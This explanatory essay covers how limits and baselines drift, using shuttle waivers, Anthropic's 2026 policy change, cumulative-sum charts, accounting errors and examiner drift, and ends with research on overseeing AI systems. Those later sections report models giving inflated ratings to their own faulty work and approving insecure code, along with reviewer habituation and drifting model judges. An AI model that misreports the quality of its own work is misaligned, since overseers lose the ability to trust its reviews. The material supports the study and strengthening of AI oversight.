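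The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior managers who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. The person who could waive the constraint was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time. As with the foam strikes before Columbia's loss, each safe return made the next waiver easier to justify. An independent waiver authority, like the one the Columbia board later recommended, could have made it harder to treat waivers as routine, especially if it had sent the running total to the head of the shuttle programme.

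### Anthropic's promise to pause

An organisation can also remove a limit before reaching it. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy that set capability levels for its models, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and specified the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment.

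Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry.

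Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models became available before longer laboratory studies were finished. Governments had acted slowly, and a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the highest levels.

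Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. It says it will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply. The policy also requires a public report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

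Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's honesty in announcing the change in advance, but argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had broken its commitments and made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He quotes Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted the company held to account. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, answers that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely.

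Anthropic's argument about competition may be correct without answering the critics. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023. Its earlier policy already let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level without equivalent protection. The new version goes further by allowing Anthropic to pass such a level first. The argument about ambiguous tests is stronger, since a threshold that nobody can measure can't serve as a clear limit. Anthropic could have fixed this by naming a test for each level and stating in advance that an unclear result would count as crossing it. It says it did apply the stricter safeguards in unclear cases.

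*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can therefore hold back without having promised to, but nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on it in February. According to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks that pausing AI development itself is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland considers Amodei's new proposals a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

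### Behaviour near the line and cases nobody foresaw

People who know the limit may aim just below it, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did with their false readings. An organisation can look for this by counting cases on either side of its limit. Suppose purchases above $10,000 need a second signature, and last year staff made 60 purchases between $9,000 and $10,000 but only eight between $10,000 and $11,000. Some staff have probably split large orders or adjusted prices.

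Results may cluster just below the limit because of cheating or because a factory worked hard to meet it. Measuring some of those cases again will show which explanation is right. A limit also allows results to get worse as long as they stay below it. In the food factory, residue could rise from 2 units to 9 without anyone having to act, and only a comparison with a fixed baseline would show how much it had risen.

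Even a well-placed limit covers only the problems its authors anticipated. A swab for food residue won't detect a loose screw in the machine, and a crew whose five swabs all passed may feel less need to look for one. The factory should let anyone stop production for a reason that isn't on the list, and ask the technician to write down anything else that seems wrong. It is safer to let people add precautions at their own discretion but require a formal waiver to remove any.

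### Moving a line without letting it drift

A badly set limit has to change, as Air Canada's experience suggests, but adjusting it slightly whenever it becomes inconvenient is another form of gradual drift. For example, a factory that raises its limit a little each year may never record a breach.

Clinical trials separate the people who can change the rules from the people who can see the results. In its guidance, the FDA advises that a monitoring committee should have no part in redesigning a trial once it has compared the treatments. Any unplanned change should come from people who haven't seen that comparison. A company can rarely keep its managers from seeing results, but it can apply a new limit only to work that starts later, so that nobody can change the limit to rescue a case already waiting for a decision.

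In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company said that the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be true, but the change is hard to judge because the company that missed the deadline also decided to relax it. Anthropic does publish every version of its policy (eight between September 2023 and May 2026) with notes on what changed, so an outsider can compare the newest version with the first and see the total change.

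A safe procedure is to review the limit on a set date, perhaps once a year, and keep the old limit in force until then. Managers can tighten it at any time, but only someone with no stake in the output should be able to loosen it. Anyone proposing a looser limit should first apply it to last year's cases. At Air Canada, aircraft touched down more than 3,000 feet along the runway in 153 landings between 2021 and 2023, but only two of those landings went beyond the airline's new touchdown limit. Before accepting such a change, a reviewer should ask for evidence that the other 151 landings left enough runway to stop.

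Frequent waivers may mean that the limit is too strict or that people have stopped taking it seriously. A reviewer can't tell which from a run of waivers without an accident. If each shuttle flight had a one in 25 chance of disaster, all six flights in a run of six would return safely 78 percent of the time (0.96^6). A reviewer would learn more from the depth of the damage to the seals after each flight than from the number of safe landings.

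## Comparing with a fixed baseline

A reviewer who queries only rises of more than 5 percent since the last review will never query a quantity that grows by 1 percent between reviews. The same reviewer would query it at the fifth review if they measured the rise from the starting point.

| Review | Rise since the last review | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 4.1% |
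| 5 | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 22.0% |

The reviewer still needs to compare each figure with the previous one. A figure that goes from 4 percent below the baseline to 4 percent above it has jumped by more than 8 percent without being 5 percent away from the baseline at either point.

### Yearly and accumulated errors in accounts

American companies used to choose between these two comparisons when deciding whether an error in their accounts was large enough to correct. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates its expenses by $20 a year for five years. Its balance sheet then shows $100 of debt that it doesn't owe. The "rollover" method counts only the $20 error that arose in the current year. The "iron curtain" method counts the full $100 error on the year-end balance sheet.

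A company must correct a material error, meaning one large enough to probably affect the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. If errors became material at $50 for this company, the rollover method would let the error grow indefinitely. The iron curtain method would catch it in the third year, when it reached $60.

The iron curtain method can also miss an error. Suppose the company removes the whole $100 in the fifth year. Its balance sheet is then correct, so the method shows no error. But $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years, so the fifth year's expenses are $80 too low and its profit is $80 too high.

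In the bulletin's other example, a company recorded $110 of this year's sales last year and $50 of next year's sales this year. This year's recorded sales are therefore $60 too low, and the recorded amount customers owe at the end of the year is $50 too high.

| Situation | Rollover | Iron curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses overstated by $20 a year for five years | $20 | $100 |
| The same error, all removed in year five | $80 | $0 |
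| Sales recorded in the wrong year | $60 | $50 |

The SEC's staff therefore expect companies to measure each error both ways and correct it if either figure is material. EY's *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2023) still covers both methods.

The staff said that if correcting an old error all at once would materially distort the current year's profit, the company should correct the earlier years' figures the next time it publishes them, even if the error was too small to matter in any of those years. Some companies had argued that such an error was too large to correct and should stay on the balance sheet for ever, but the staff disagreed.

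### Adding up small deviations

The accountant in these examples knows how large the error is. Most measurements also vary by chance, so one reading slightly above the baseline means little. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the deviations, so that many small ones in the same direction eventually set off an alarm. According to JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a statistical software guide, these charts are useful for detecting small shifts, including gradual drift. The version that watches for a rise uses this formula:

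S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the reading in period t, measured in standard deviations above the baseline, and k is an allowance for chance variation. S is the running total, which starts at zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h. The formula keeps S at or above zero so that a long run of good readings can't offset a later deterioration and hide it.

Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and a reading rises by 0.1 standard deviations each period with no chance variation. The total stays at zero for five periods and then grows by a larger amount each period.

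| Period | Reading | Reading minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | **4.5** |

The cumulative-sum alarm goes off in period 14. A rule that waits for a single reading more than three standard deviations above the baseline gives no alarm until period 31. The difference would be smaller in practice, because random variation would probably push a reading over that limit earlier. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance of this happening by period 19 is slightly better than even. Random variation also tends to bring the cumulative-sum alarm forward, but by less.

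A more sensitive chart also gives more false alarms. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline produce a false alarm about once in 370 readings. Watching only for rises halves the rate, to about one in 740. The cumulative-sum chart in the example would give a false alarm about every 340 readings. Raising h from 4 to 5 lengthens that interval to about 930 readings and delays the alarm in the example by only one period. The chart then gives fewer false alarms than the single-reading limit and still detects this drift much sooner.

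A hospital that took one reading a month on each of 100 such charts would have three or four false alarms a year with h at 4, and about one with h at 5. Each takes staff time to investigate, and staff may "fix" something that was working properly. SAS, another software company, lists an economic approach among the ways to choose h and k, which in practice means weighing the cost of false alarms against the cost of finding a real problem late. A few wasted investigations are worth accepting if a late alarm could lead to deaths.

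The chart works only if its baseline stays fixed. In SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, the target defaults to the average of the data if the user doesn't enter one. In the example, the first 20 readings average 1.05. With that average as the target, the running total reaches only 1.25 by period 20, and the alarm never goes off.

### Marking old essays again

Examiners can drift too, becoming more generous or stricter without realising it. Exam boards can check for this by mixing many answers from an earlier year with new ones. If the average mark for the old answers changes by more than chance would explain, the marking has probably changed.

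The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, uses this method. NCES, the federal agency that runs the tests, explains in *t statistics* that supervisors divide the average change in marks by its standard error. If the result is above 1.5 or below −1.5, the examiners stop, and they usually discuss sample answers or retrain before continuing.

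Suppose 400 old answers score an average of 0.06 points higher than before, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6 ÷ √400 = 0.03, so the shift is 0.06 ÷ 0.03 = 2 standard errors and marking stops. Nobody could notice this shift by reading a single answer. The rule also stops marking about 15 percent of the time when nothing has changed, which is acceptable here because a false alarm usually leads only to a discussion or some retraining.

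The average mark can stay the same even if examiners have become too generous to weak answers and too harsh on strong ones, so NCES also checks how often the old and new marks agree. For answers worth two or three points, this rate should be within 8 percent of the rate at which two examiners agreed in the earlier year.

Findings vary on how much examiners drift. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on marking describes a study in which 16 examiners marked writing for a week and then re-marked scripts from the first day. Ten had become measurably stricter or more lenient. In a Californian study, examiners unknowingly read the same two essays a year apart and gave the same score, on a six-point scale, only 20 percent of the time. Their marking was inconsistent, but the result doesn't show whether their standards moved in one direction. Another study followed examiners for ten years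 and found that most stayed about as strict as they had been.

Individual drift may largely cancel out across a large test. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports the company's own analysis of tests used in several American states from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics marking was fairly stable, while essay marking became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' final scores was less than one point on scales covering 432 to 582 points.

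A small change can still matter near a pass mark. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues had a state's first-year tests marked again to adjust for differences in strictness between two years. The adjustment changed which students counted as proficient in writing. Examiners had not become consistently stricter or more lenient across grades and subjects, so no single correction would have suited every test.

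The choice of old answers can also make standards appear to have changed. Suppose an exam board re-marks 100 essays that originally received the top mark, and 20 now get less. The examiners may seem stricter, but a top mark can only stay the same or fall, and some of those essays were probably lucky the first time. The board should check how often a second examiner lowered top marks in the original year. If that examiner also lowered about 20 in every 100, there is no sign of drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this problem and found that only methods that allowed for it in this way worked.

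Simply giving examiners a fixed example is less reliable. An average essay tends to get a lower mark after several good essays than after several poor ones. According to Meadows and Billington, this still happened when researchers gave examiners model essays to refer to, and when they warned examiners about the effect. A reviewer can have the baseline in front of them and still judge each case against the last few. With re-marking, someone else compares the marks, so the check doesn't depend on the reviewer's ability to make the comparison.

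Telling an examiner about drift can also lead them to overcorrect. Meadows and Billington describe one set of checks in which some examiners who seemed lenient early on looked severe when supervisors secretly checked them again later. A supervisor should therefore repeat the check after giving feedback.

### Shifting baselines

A baseline can move even if nobody decides to change it. In 1995 Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation then took the smaller stocks as normal. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. One of his examples came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna caught in his nets.

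If a fish stock shrinks by 20 percent during each scientist's career, no scientist sees a collapse, but after four successive careers 59 percent of the fish are gone. Interviews suggest that fishers also lose track of how abundant fish used to be. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues reported on 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Young fishers can't notice the loss of a species they have never caught, though some of the oldest may have remembered the past as better than it was.

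Rotated reviewers can likewise take inherited work as normal, which is another reason to pass on the original figures at every handover.

British mathematics exams show how much the starting date can matter. Official reviews of the A-level, which students take before university, found a slight fall in standards between 1995 and 1998 and none from 1998 to 2007. For *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues took 66 scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, retyped the questions and copied out the answers to hide their age. Twenty doctoral students in mathematics then compared pairs of answers and chose which was by the better mathematician. None of them guessed the purpose of the study.

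The judges' choices showed that standards had fallen since the 1960s, but gave no evidence of a decline since the 1990s. Loughborough University's *No evidence of a decline in A-level maths standards since the 1990s* (2016) reports that a B today is equivalent to an E, the lowest pass, in the 1960s. The official reviews may have been right about the years they covered, but they began too late to find most of the decline. The archive had no suitable scripts from the 1970s or 1980s, so the study can't show whether standards fell gradually or suddenly.

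### Choosing a baseline

A single early reading makes a poor baseline because it may be unusually high or low. If the first reading sets the baseline on the cumulative-sum chart one standard deviation too high, the alarm goes off in period 24 instead of period 14. Averaging 25 early readings reduces the typical error to 0.2 standard deviations, which would shift the alarm by about two periods.

The baseline also has to cover enough of the work. NAEP had tracked students' writing since 1984 using the same tasks, but in 2000 its governing board decided to discard the latest results and take the 1994 and 1996 results off its website. Education Week (2000) reports that the main problem was having only five or six writing tasks. Students do better on some tasks than on others, so a handful can't reliably measure how well they write. Scores for 13- and 14-year-olds had jumped in 1992 and dropped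 again in 1994, and nobody could explain why. A separate NAEP writing test introduced in 1998 used 20 tasks for each age group.

If the work was already bad at the start, comparing it with the baseline will show only that it hasn't got worse. The reviewer also needs an outside standard, such as a legal safety limit or the true balance in a bank account. A cumulative-sum chart can help if its baseline is the level the work should be at, rather than the level it started at. JMP describes giving the running total a head start so that the chart responds faster if something is wrong from the beginning. If readings are always one standard deviation too high, starting the total at 2 instead of zero triggers the alarm at the fifth reading instead of the ninth, but it also causes a few more false alarms.

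An organisation with no early measurements can sometimes reconstruct a baseline from old photographs, stored samples or original contracts. Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to make more use of old accounts for this purpose. Such records are often patchy, but a rough estimate from 20 years ago may still reveal more about gradual drift than an exact figure from last year.

### Legitimate change or drift

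Work can move away from its baseline for good reasons. Accountants distinguish between an error, such as overlooking facts that were available at the time, and a change of estimate based on new information. A reviewer can apply the same distinction to other work by asking what was learned before each change, who approved it and when. If a cleaning routine is ten minutes shorter because the factory bought a better machine, there should be a purchase order, but if nobody can remember deciding to shorten it, the change is probably drift.

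Separate decisions can add up to drift even when each has a plausible reason. Suppose a company revises an estimate every year, and new information is equally likely to raise or lower it. The chance of ten rises in a row is then one in 1,024. Some figures rise for ordinary reasons such as inflation, so the reviewer should remove their effect first. If the remaining changes nearly always favour the managers, the reviewer should re-examine all the reasons together.

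A deliberate change in the rules can be hard to tell from a gradual change in how people apply them. In *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023) found four studies in which pathologists re-examined old prostate samples. In the latest, pathologists using current criteria gave 66 percent of samples from 1985 to 1995 a more serious grade than the original, and 3 percent a less serious one. But an international society of pathologists had changed the grading system in 2005 (*The importance of histopathologic review of biopsies in patients with prostate cancer*), so some of the upgrades reflect the new rules.

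Researchers could estimate how much of the change in grades comes from drift by having today's pathologists grade the same samples under both the old and new criteria. If the pathologists upgraded 20 of 100 samples under the old criteria and 60 under the new, that would suggest that about 20 upgrades came from drift and the other 40 from the new criteria. This works only if pathologists trained on the new criteria can still apply the old ones.

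Judging old work only by today's rules can be unfair. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study in which examiners marked A-level scripts from 1963 against the criteria of 1973. The syllabus had changed, so students from 1963 got no credit for skills the new criteria left out. In Jones and colleagues' own study, the judges avoided this problem by using no marking scheme and simply choosing the better mathematician. Even so, some scholars think no comparison across different syllabuses can be fair.

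### When to reset

Resetting the baseline too often removes its benefit. If a quantity grows by 1 percent between reviews and the reviewer resets the baseline after every fourth one, the measured rise never exceeds 4.1 percent, so it never reaches a 5 percent limit, however large the quantity becomes.

Resetting after an alarm can be just as harmful. In the cumulative-sum example, suppose staff clear the running total in period 14 without fixing the cause. The alarm goes off again in period 18 if they keep the original baseline, but not until period 28 if they make the current reading the new baseline.

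A new product or a better way of measuring can be a good reason to reset the baseline. NAEP's governing board has ended some long-running comparisons when it thought circumstances had changed enough. As with waivers of a fixed limit, someone with no stake in the result should approve the reset and record the reason.

A company may also have to deal with old errors when it adopts a stricter comparison. When the SEC's staff introduced their bulletin, they let companies that had properly followed one of the old methods correct accumulated errors through a single adjustment to their opening balances. Those companies had to disclose the size of each error, how and when it arose, and that they had previously considered it immaterial, so outsiders could see what the adjustment had corrected. *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors reacted badly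 to these disclosures, and linked the reaction partly to cases where the current auditor had originally let the error pass.

An organisation that changes its method of measurement should use the old and new methods side by side for a while, as developers should when they replace a fixed test set for an AI model. Suppose a food factory's residue readings were 2 units when it opened, and it now wants to switch to a different swab test. It uses both tests on the same 30 surfaces and finds that the new one reads about 25 percent higher, so the original 2 units correspond to about 2.5 on the new test. If the new test now reads 10, residue has roughly quadrupled since the factory opened. If the factory had taken 10 as its new baseline, its records would not show that increase.

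## Rotating and refreshing the oversight of AI systems

AI systems now write software, answer customers and mark each other's work, and a person, another AI model or an outside organisation has to keep judging whether the results are good enough. Research on how these reviewers' standards hold up over time is much newer than the research on auditors. Most of it dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns code, where researchers can easily count approvals and plant errors.

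### People who approve AI-written code

An AI coding agent is a system that can write and test software with little human help. When it finishes a change, it usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to a project's shared code. A person then approves the proposal, asks for changes or just leaves comments.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that these reviewers become less careful with practice. They used seven months of records from 2025 for popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their sample has 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. They sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths.

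| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by half while comments fell by 22 percent. These figures overstate the change in a typical reviewer, because they compare only the first and last tenths and give prolific reviewers more weight. When Yu and colleagues split each person's record into an early and a late half, the average approval rate rose from 30.5 to 36.6 percent. About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, and 28 percent became less approving.

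The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The records don't show how much of that time reviewers spent reading, and a growing backlog could explain the delay.

If reviewers had become more lenient overall, they should have approved a larger share of human-written code too. In January 2025, reviewers on the same projects approved 37.8 percent of human-written pull requests and 30.7 percent of those from agents. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, about ten points below the rate for agents. But these rates cover everyone who reviewed in a given month, so the gap may partly reflect who was reviewing and what kind of work people still did by hand. Only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to compare each person's own rates over time.

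The main rival explanation is that the agents' code improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They give three reasons to suspect habituation anyway. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, pull requests did not get smaller, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most.

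These reasons are suggestive but not strong. Every reviewer gains experience as time passes, so a statistical model can't separate the effects of experience and date well, and better code would also get fewer comments and more approvals. A direct test would be to give reviewers who have never seen agents' code a mixture of pull requests from January and July with the dates removed. The code has improved if they approve 30 in 100 from January and 42 in 100 from July, but the regular reviewers have changed if they approve 30 in 100 from each month.

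Yu and colleagues advise teams to rotate reviewers, re-examine long runs of approvals by one person and show reviewers how their own approval rates are changing. They did not test these measures. In their data, approval rates among people who had reviewed code from several agents rose by nine or ten percentage points each for GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. The rate fell for Cursor, but that figure is based on only ten reviewers. If the rise is habituation, it seems to extend to AI-written code in general. Moving a reviewer from one agent's work to another's may therefore do little, and the reviewer may need to review something other than AI-written code for a while.

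### Shifts, rotation and practice without AI

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less ready when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to people who supervise AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They argue that supervision wears down the skills it depends on, because people who approve an agent's work all day stop doing that work themselves.

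They propose several changes to how organisations schedule and train supervisors:

- Shifts would divide the supervision of long or risky tasks among several people, so that each can rest.
- Enforced breaks would end long sessions before attention fails.
- Rotation would move people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without.
- Regular exercises without AI would preserve the skills a supervisor needs to recognise bad work.
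- Known errors planted in an agent's output would show whether supervisors are still paying attention, and a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Unlike a rotated auditor, the supervisor returns to the same work after a spell away, so the team loses little knowledge, but the supervisor still has old approvals to defend. This rotation may restore attention and skill without removing the motive to overlook an earlier mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that nobody should supervise work that they benefit from approving. They warn that tracking how quickly people approve things is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the figures to judge performance.

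Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight by the period each person monitors. In one of their examples, software looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects its errors patient by patient, while a safety officer looks for drift in the system as a whole. That division suits gradual drift, because noticing a fall in accuracy from 95 to 92 percent requires results from many scans, such as a month's worth.

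Neither paper reports a trial of rotation. An organisation could run one by randomly assigning some reviewers to rotate and the rest to stay, then planting the same kinds of error in the work both groups review. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the share of errors caught from 60 to 70 percent, it would have to plant about 360 errors in each group, and more if reviewers differ widely in skill. A large software company handles enough pull requests to do this within a few months, but someone would have to remove the planted errors before the code goes into use.

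### A model reviewing its own work

Many developers ask an AI model to check what it has just written. If it does so in the same conversation, it can still draw on its earlier reasoning. A new conversation contains none of that text unless somebody supplies it, so starting one is the easiest way to get a fresh look.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same work in different positions in a conversation. The models tended to rate code as more correct, and risky actions as safer, when the work appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new session. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve insecure code. Just telling a model that it had written the work did not have this effect.

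The ratings also became less informative. On a set of programming tasks, a model judging in a new session scored a working solution above a faulty one about 99 percent of the time. The figure fell to 89 percent when the model rated the solution in the same reply that produced it, and to 92 percent when it did so one turn later. The models inflated their ratings mostly for faulty work, where a check needs to be strictest. Letting them reason longer before answering did not reliably help.

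A year earlier, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) had similarly found that most of the models it tested could correct an error that came from outside but left the same error alone in their own output. Making a model continue with a word such as "But" or "However" led it to correct more of its own errors. The models evidently had the ability, but whether they used it depended on how the error reached them.

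### Does a new session find more errors?

A less biased rating is useful only if the review catches more faults. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work that a Claude model had written, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed the work under four arrangements. F1, in the last column, is a standard score that combines the two columns before it.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
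|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second time | The conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was no better at finding errors than a single review in the old one, though it produced fewer false alarms. The difference in their F1 scores could be due to chance. Averaged over three runs, a repeated review in the same session was clearly worse than a review in a new one, although the two were level in the third run.

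Song originally reported that a new session also beat a single same-session review, but withdrew that conclusion after checking the records. In one run, 92 percent of the error descriptions also appeared in the script that had created the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had written them. Without that run, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the result is a weak basis for a rule.

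In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) got a clearer result, having registered their main predictions in advance. A model wrote three small programs and tests for them. In a new session, the same model wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. The researchers ran both sets of tests on 46 deliberately faulty versions of the programs. The first session's tests caught 85.1 percent of the faults on average, and the new session's tests caught 95.4 percent.

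The builder wrote correct code but did not test everything the code did. For example, the code tied each repeated payment request to the user, so that logging in again could not cause a second payment, but the builder never wrote a test for this. When the researchers removed this protection and introduced a similar fault, the builder's tests missed the faults in all ten attempts, while the new session caught them in six. The new session also asked about unclear points in the specification.

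More effort could explain part of this. The new session used about 126,000 extra tokens (the units of text that models process) for each program. It also saw some faulty versions that its first tests had missed and could add tests to catch them. Giving the builder the same budget and help would show how much the new session itself contributed.

The additional tests required more computing, and in eight of 15 runs at least one of them rejected a correct program, even after the researchers allowed for a defect in their own testing software. Letting such tests block a release automatically will hold up good work, so a person should look at any disagreement between the builder and the reviewer.

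*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. The table shows the range of average results for two of the approaches on two sets of programming tasks.

| Approach | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rechecks its own work before finishing | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points |
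| A separate critic reviews it in a new session | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points |

The separate critic was also cheaper, adding at most 25 percent to the total cost, compared with 48 to 76 percent for designs that rejected the agent's first attempt and made it check again. But the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus and never the model that had written the code, so the gain could come from the new session, the different model or both.

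Given this evidence, a developer can reasonably pay for a separate review in a new session, since it usually helps and costs little. There is weaker evidence that a new session alone, with the same model and effort, will catch many more errors.

### Notes that carry the drift

A human reviewer who leaves the job takes much of their knowledge with them, whereas a model's successor can receive every note from the previous session in seconds. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, observe that developers can copy, modify or restart an AI agent at almost no cost. An organisation could therefore use a new AI reviewer for every case, which would be impractical with human auditors.

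Notes passed between sessions may contain the judgements that a fresh reviewer should question. Suppose a model reviewing payment software writes in its notes that a rounding warning is harmless. That was true when the warning affected one customer a day, but it now affects a thousand. Restarting the reviewer each morning won't help, because every new session that reads the note will begin by dismissing the warning.

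Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, describes a pilot from an earlier report in which models worked in a chain and each could see the conclusions of those before it. The later models merely confirmed what they read. Zhang and colleagues showed some critics only the task and the finished changes, and showed others a full record of how the agent had worked as well. The record improved the average result on one set of tasks but not consistently on the other, and it raised the cost of the critic by 29 to 43 percent. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving the record out by default.

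Separating facts from conclusions helps a new AI session, as it does a human successor. The new session should receive the specification, the original figures and a list of confirmed faults, but not the previous session's opinion of what is safe to ignore. With a model, it is also simple to test whether the notes are harmful by running two new sessions on the same case and giving the notes to only one. If the session without notes keeps objecting to things the other accepts, a person should read the notes.

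### Copies with the same blind spots

A new session removes the conversation but leaves the model's training unchanged. If that training never taught the model to recognise a certain kind of fault, the model will probably miss it in every new session. As the earlier calculation on independent blind spots showed, a second reviewer adds most when it can detect faults that the first can't.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song measured this with the same 150 planted errors. When two sessions used the same model, both found 52 percent of the errors that either found. When they used different models, this overlap was between 37 and 46 percent. Two reviews by the original model together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another company, together found 85.

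Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's advantage may come from using a better reviewer and not from variety. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than the original reviewing its own work. Sion and April also tried a reviewer from another company, which caught only 85.1 percent of their faults, no more than the builder's own tests did. Both experiments suggest that skill should count for more than a different origin when choosing the second model.

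Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analyzed more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

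Adding more copies of a critic brings diminishing returns. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one critic raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 56.8 to 62.7 percent, and four critics raised it only to 65.8 percent. Some of the remaining tasks may have been too hard for the agent to repair, but shared blind spots would produce the same pattern.

### Model judges whose standards move

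Companies often use a model to score thousands of answers a day, for example from a customer service system, and watch the average score for signs that the system is getting worse. The average can be misleading in several ways.

*Who Drifted* (2026) points out that the company supplying a judge can update it without telling anyone, so a fall in scores may mean that the system has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Its remedy is to keep a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that people have already scored, and to have the judge rescore them at intervals. Because the anchors stay the same, any change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. The method uses a statistical test designed for continuous monitoring, which avoids the kind of false alarms that repeated checks of the data cause in clinical trials.

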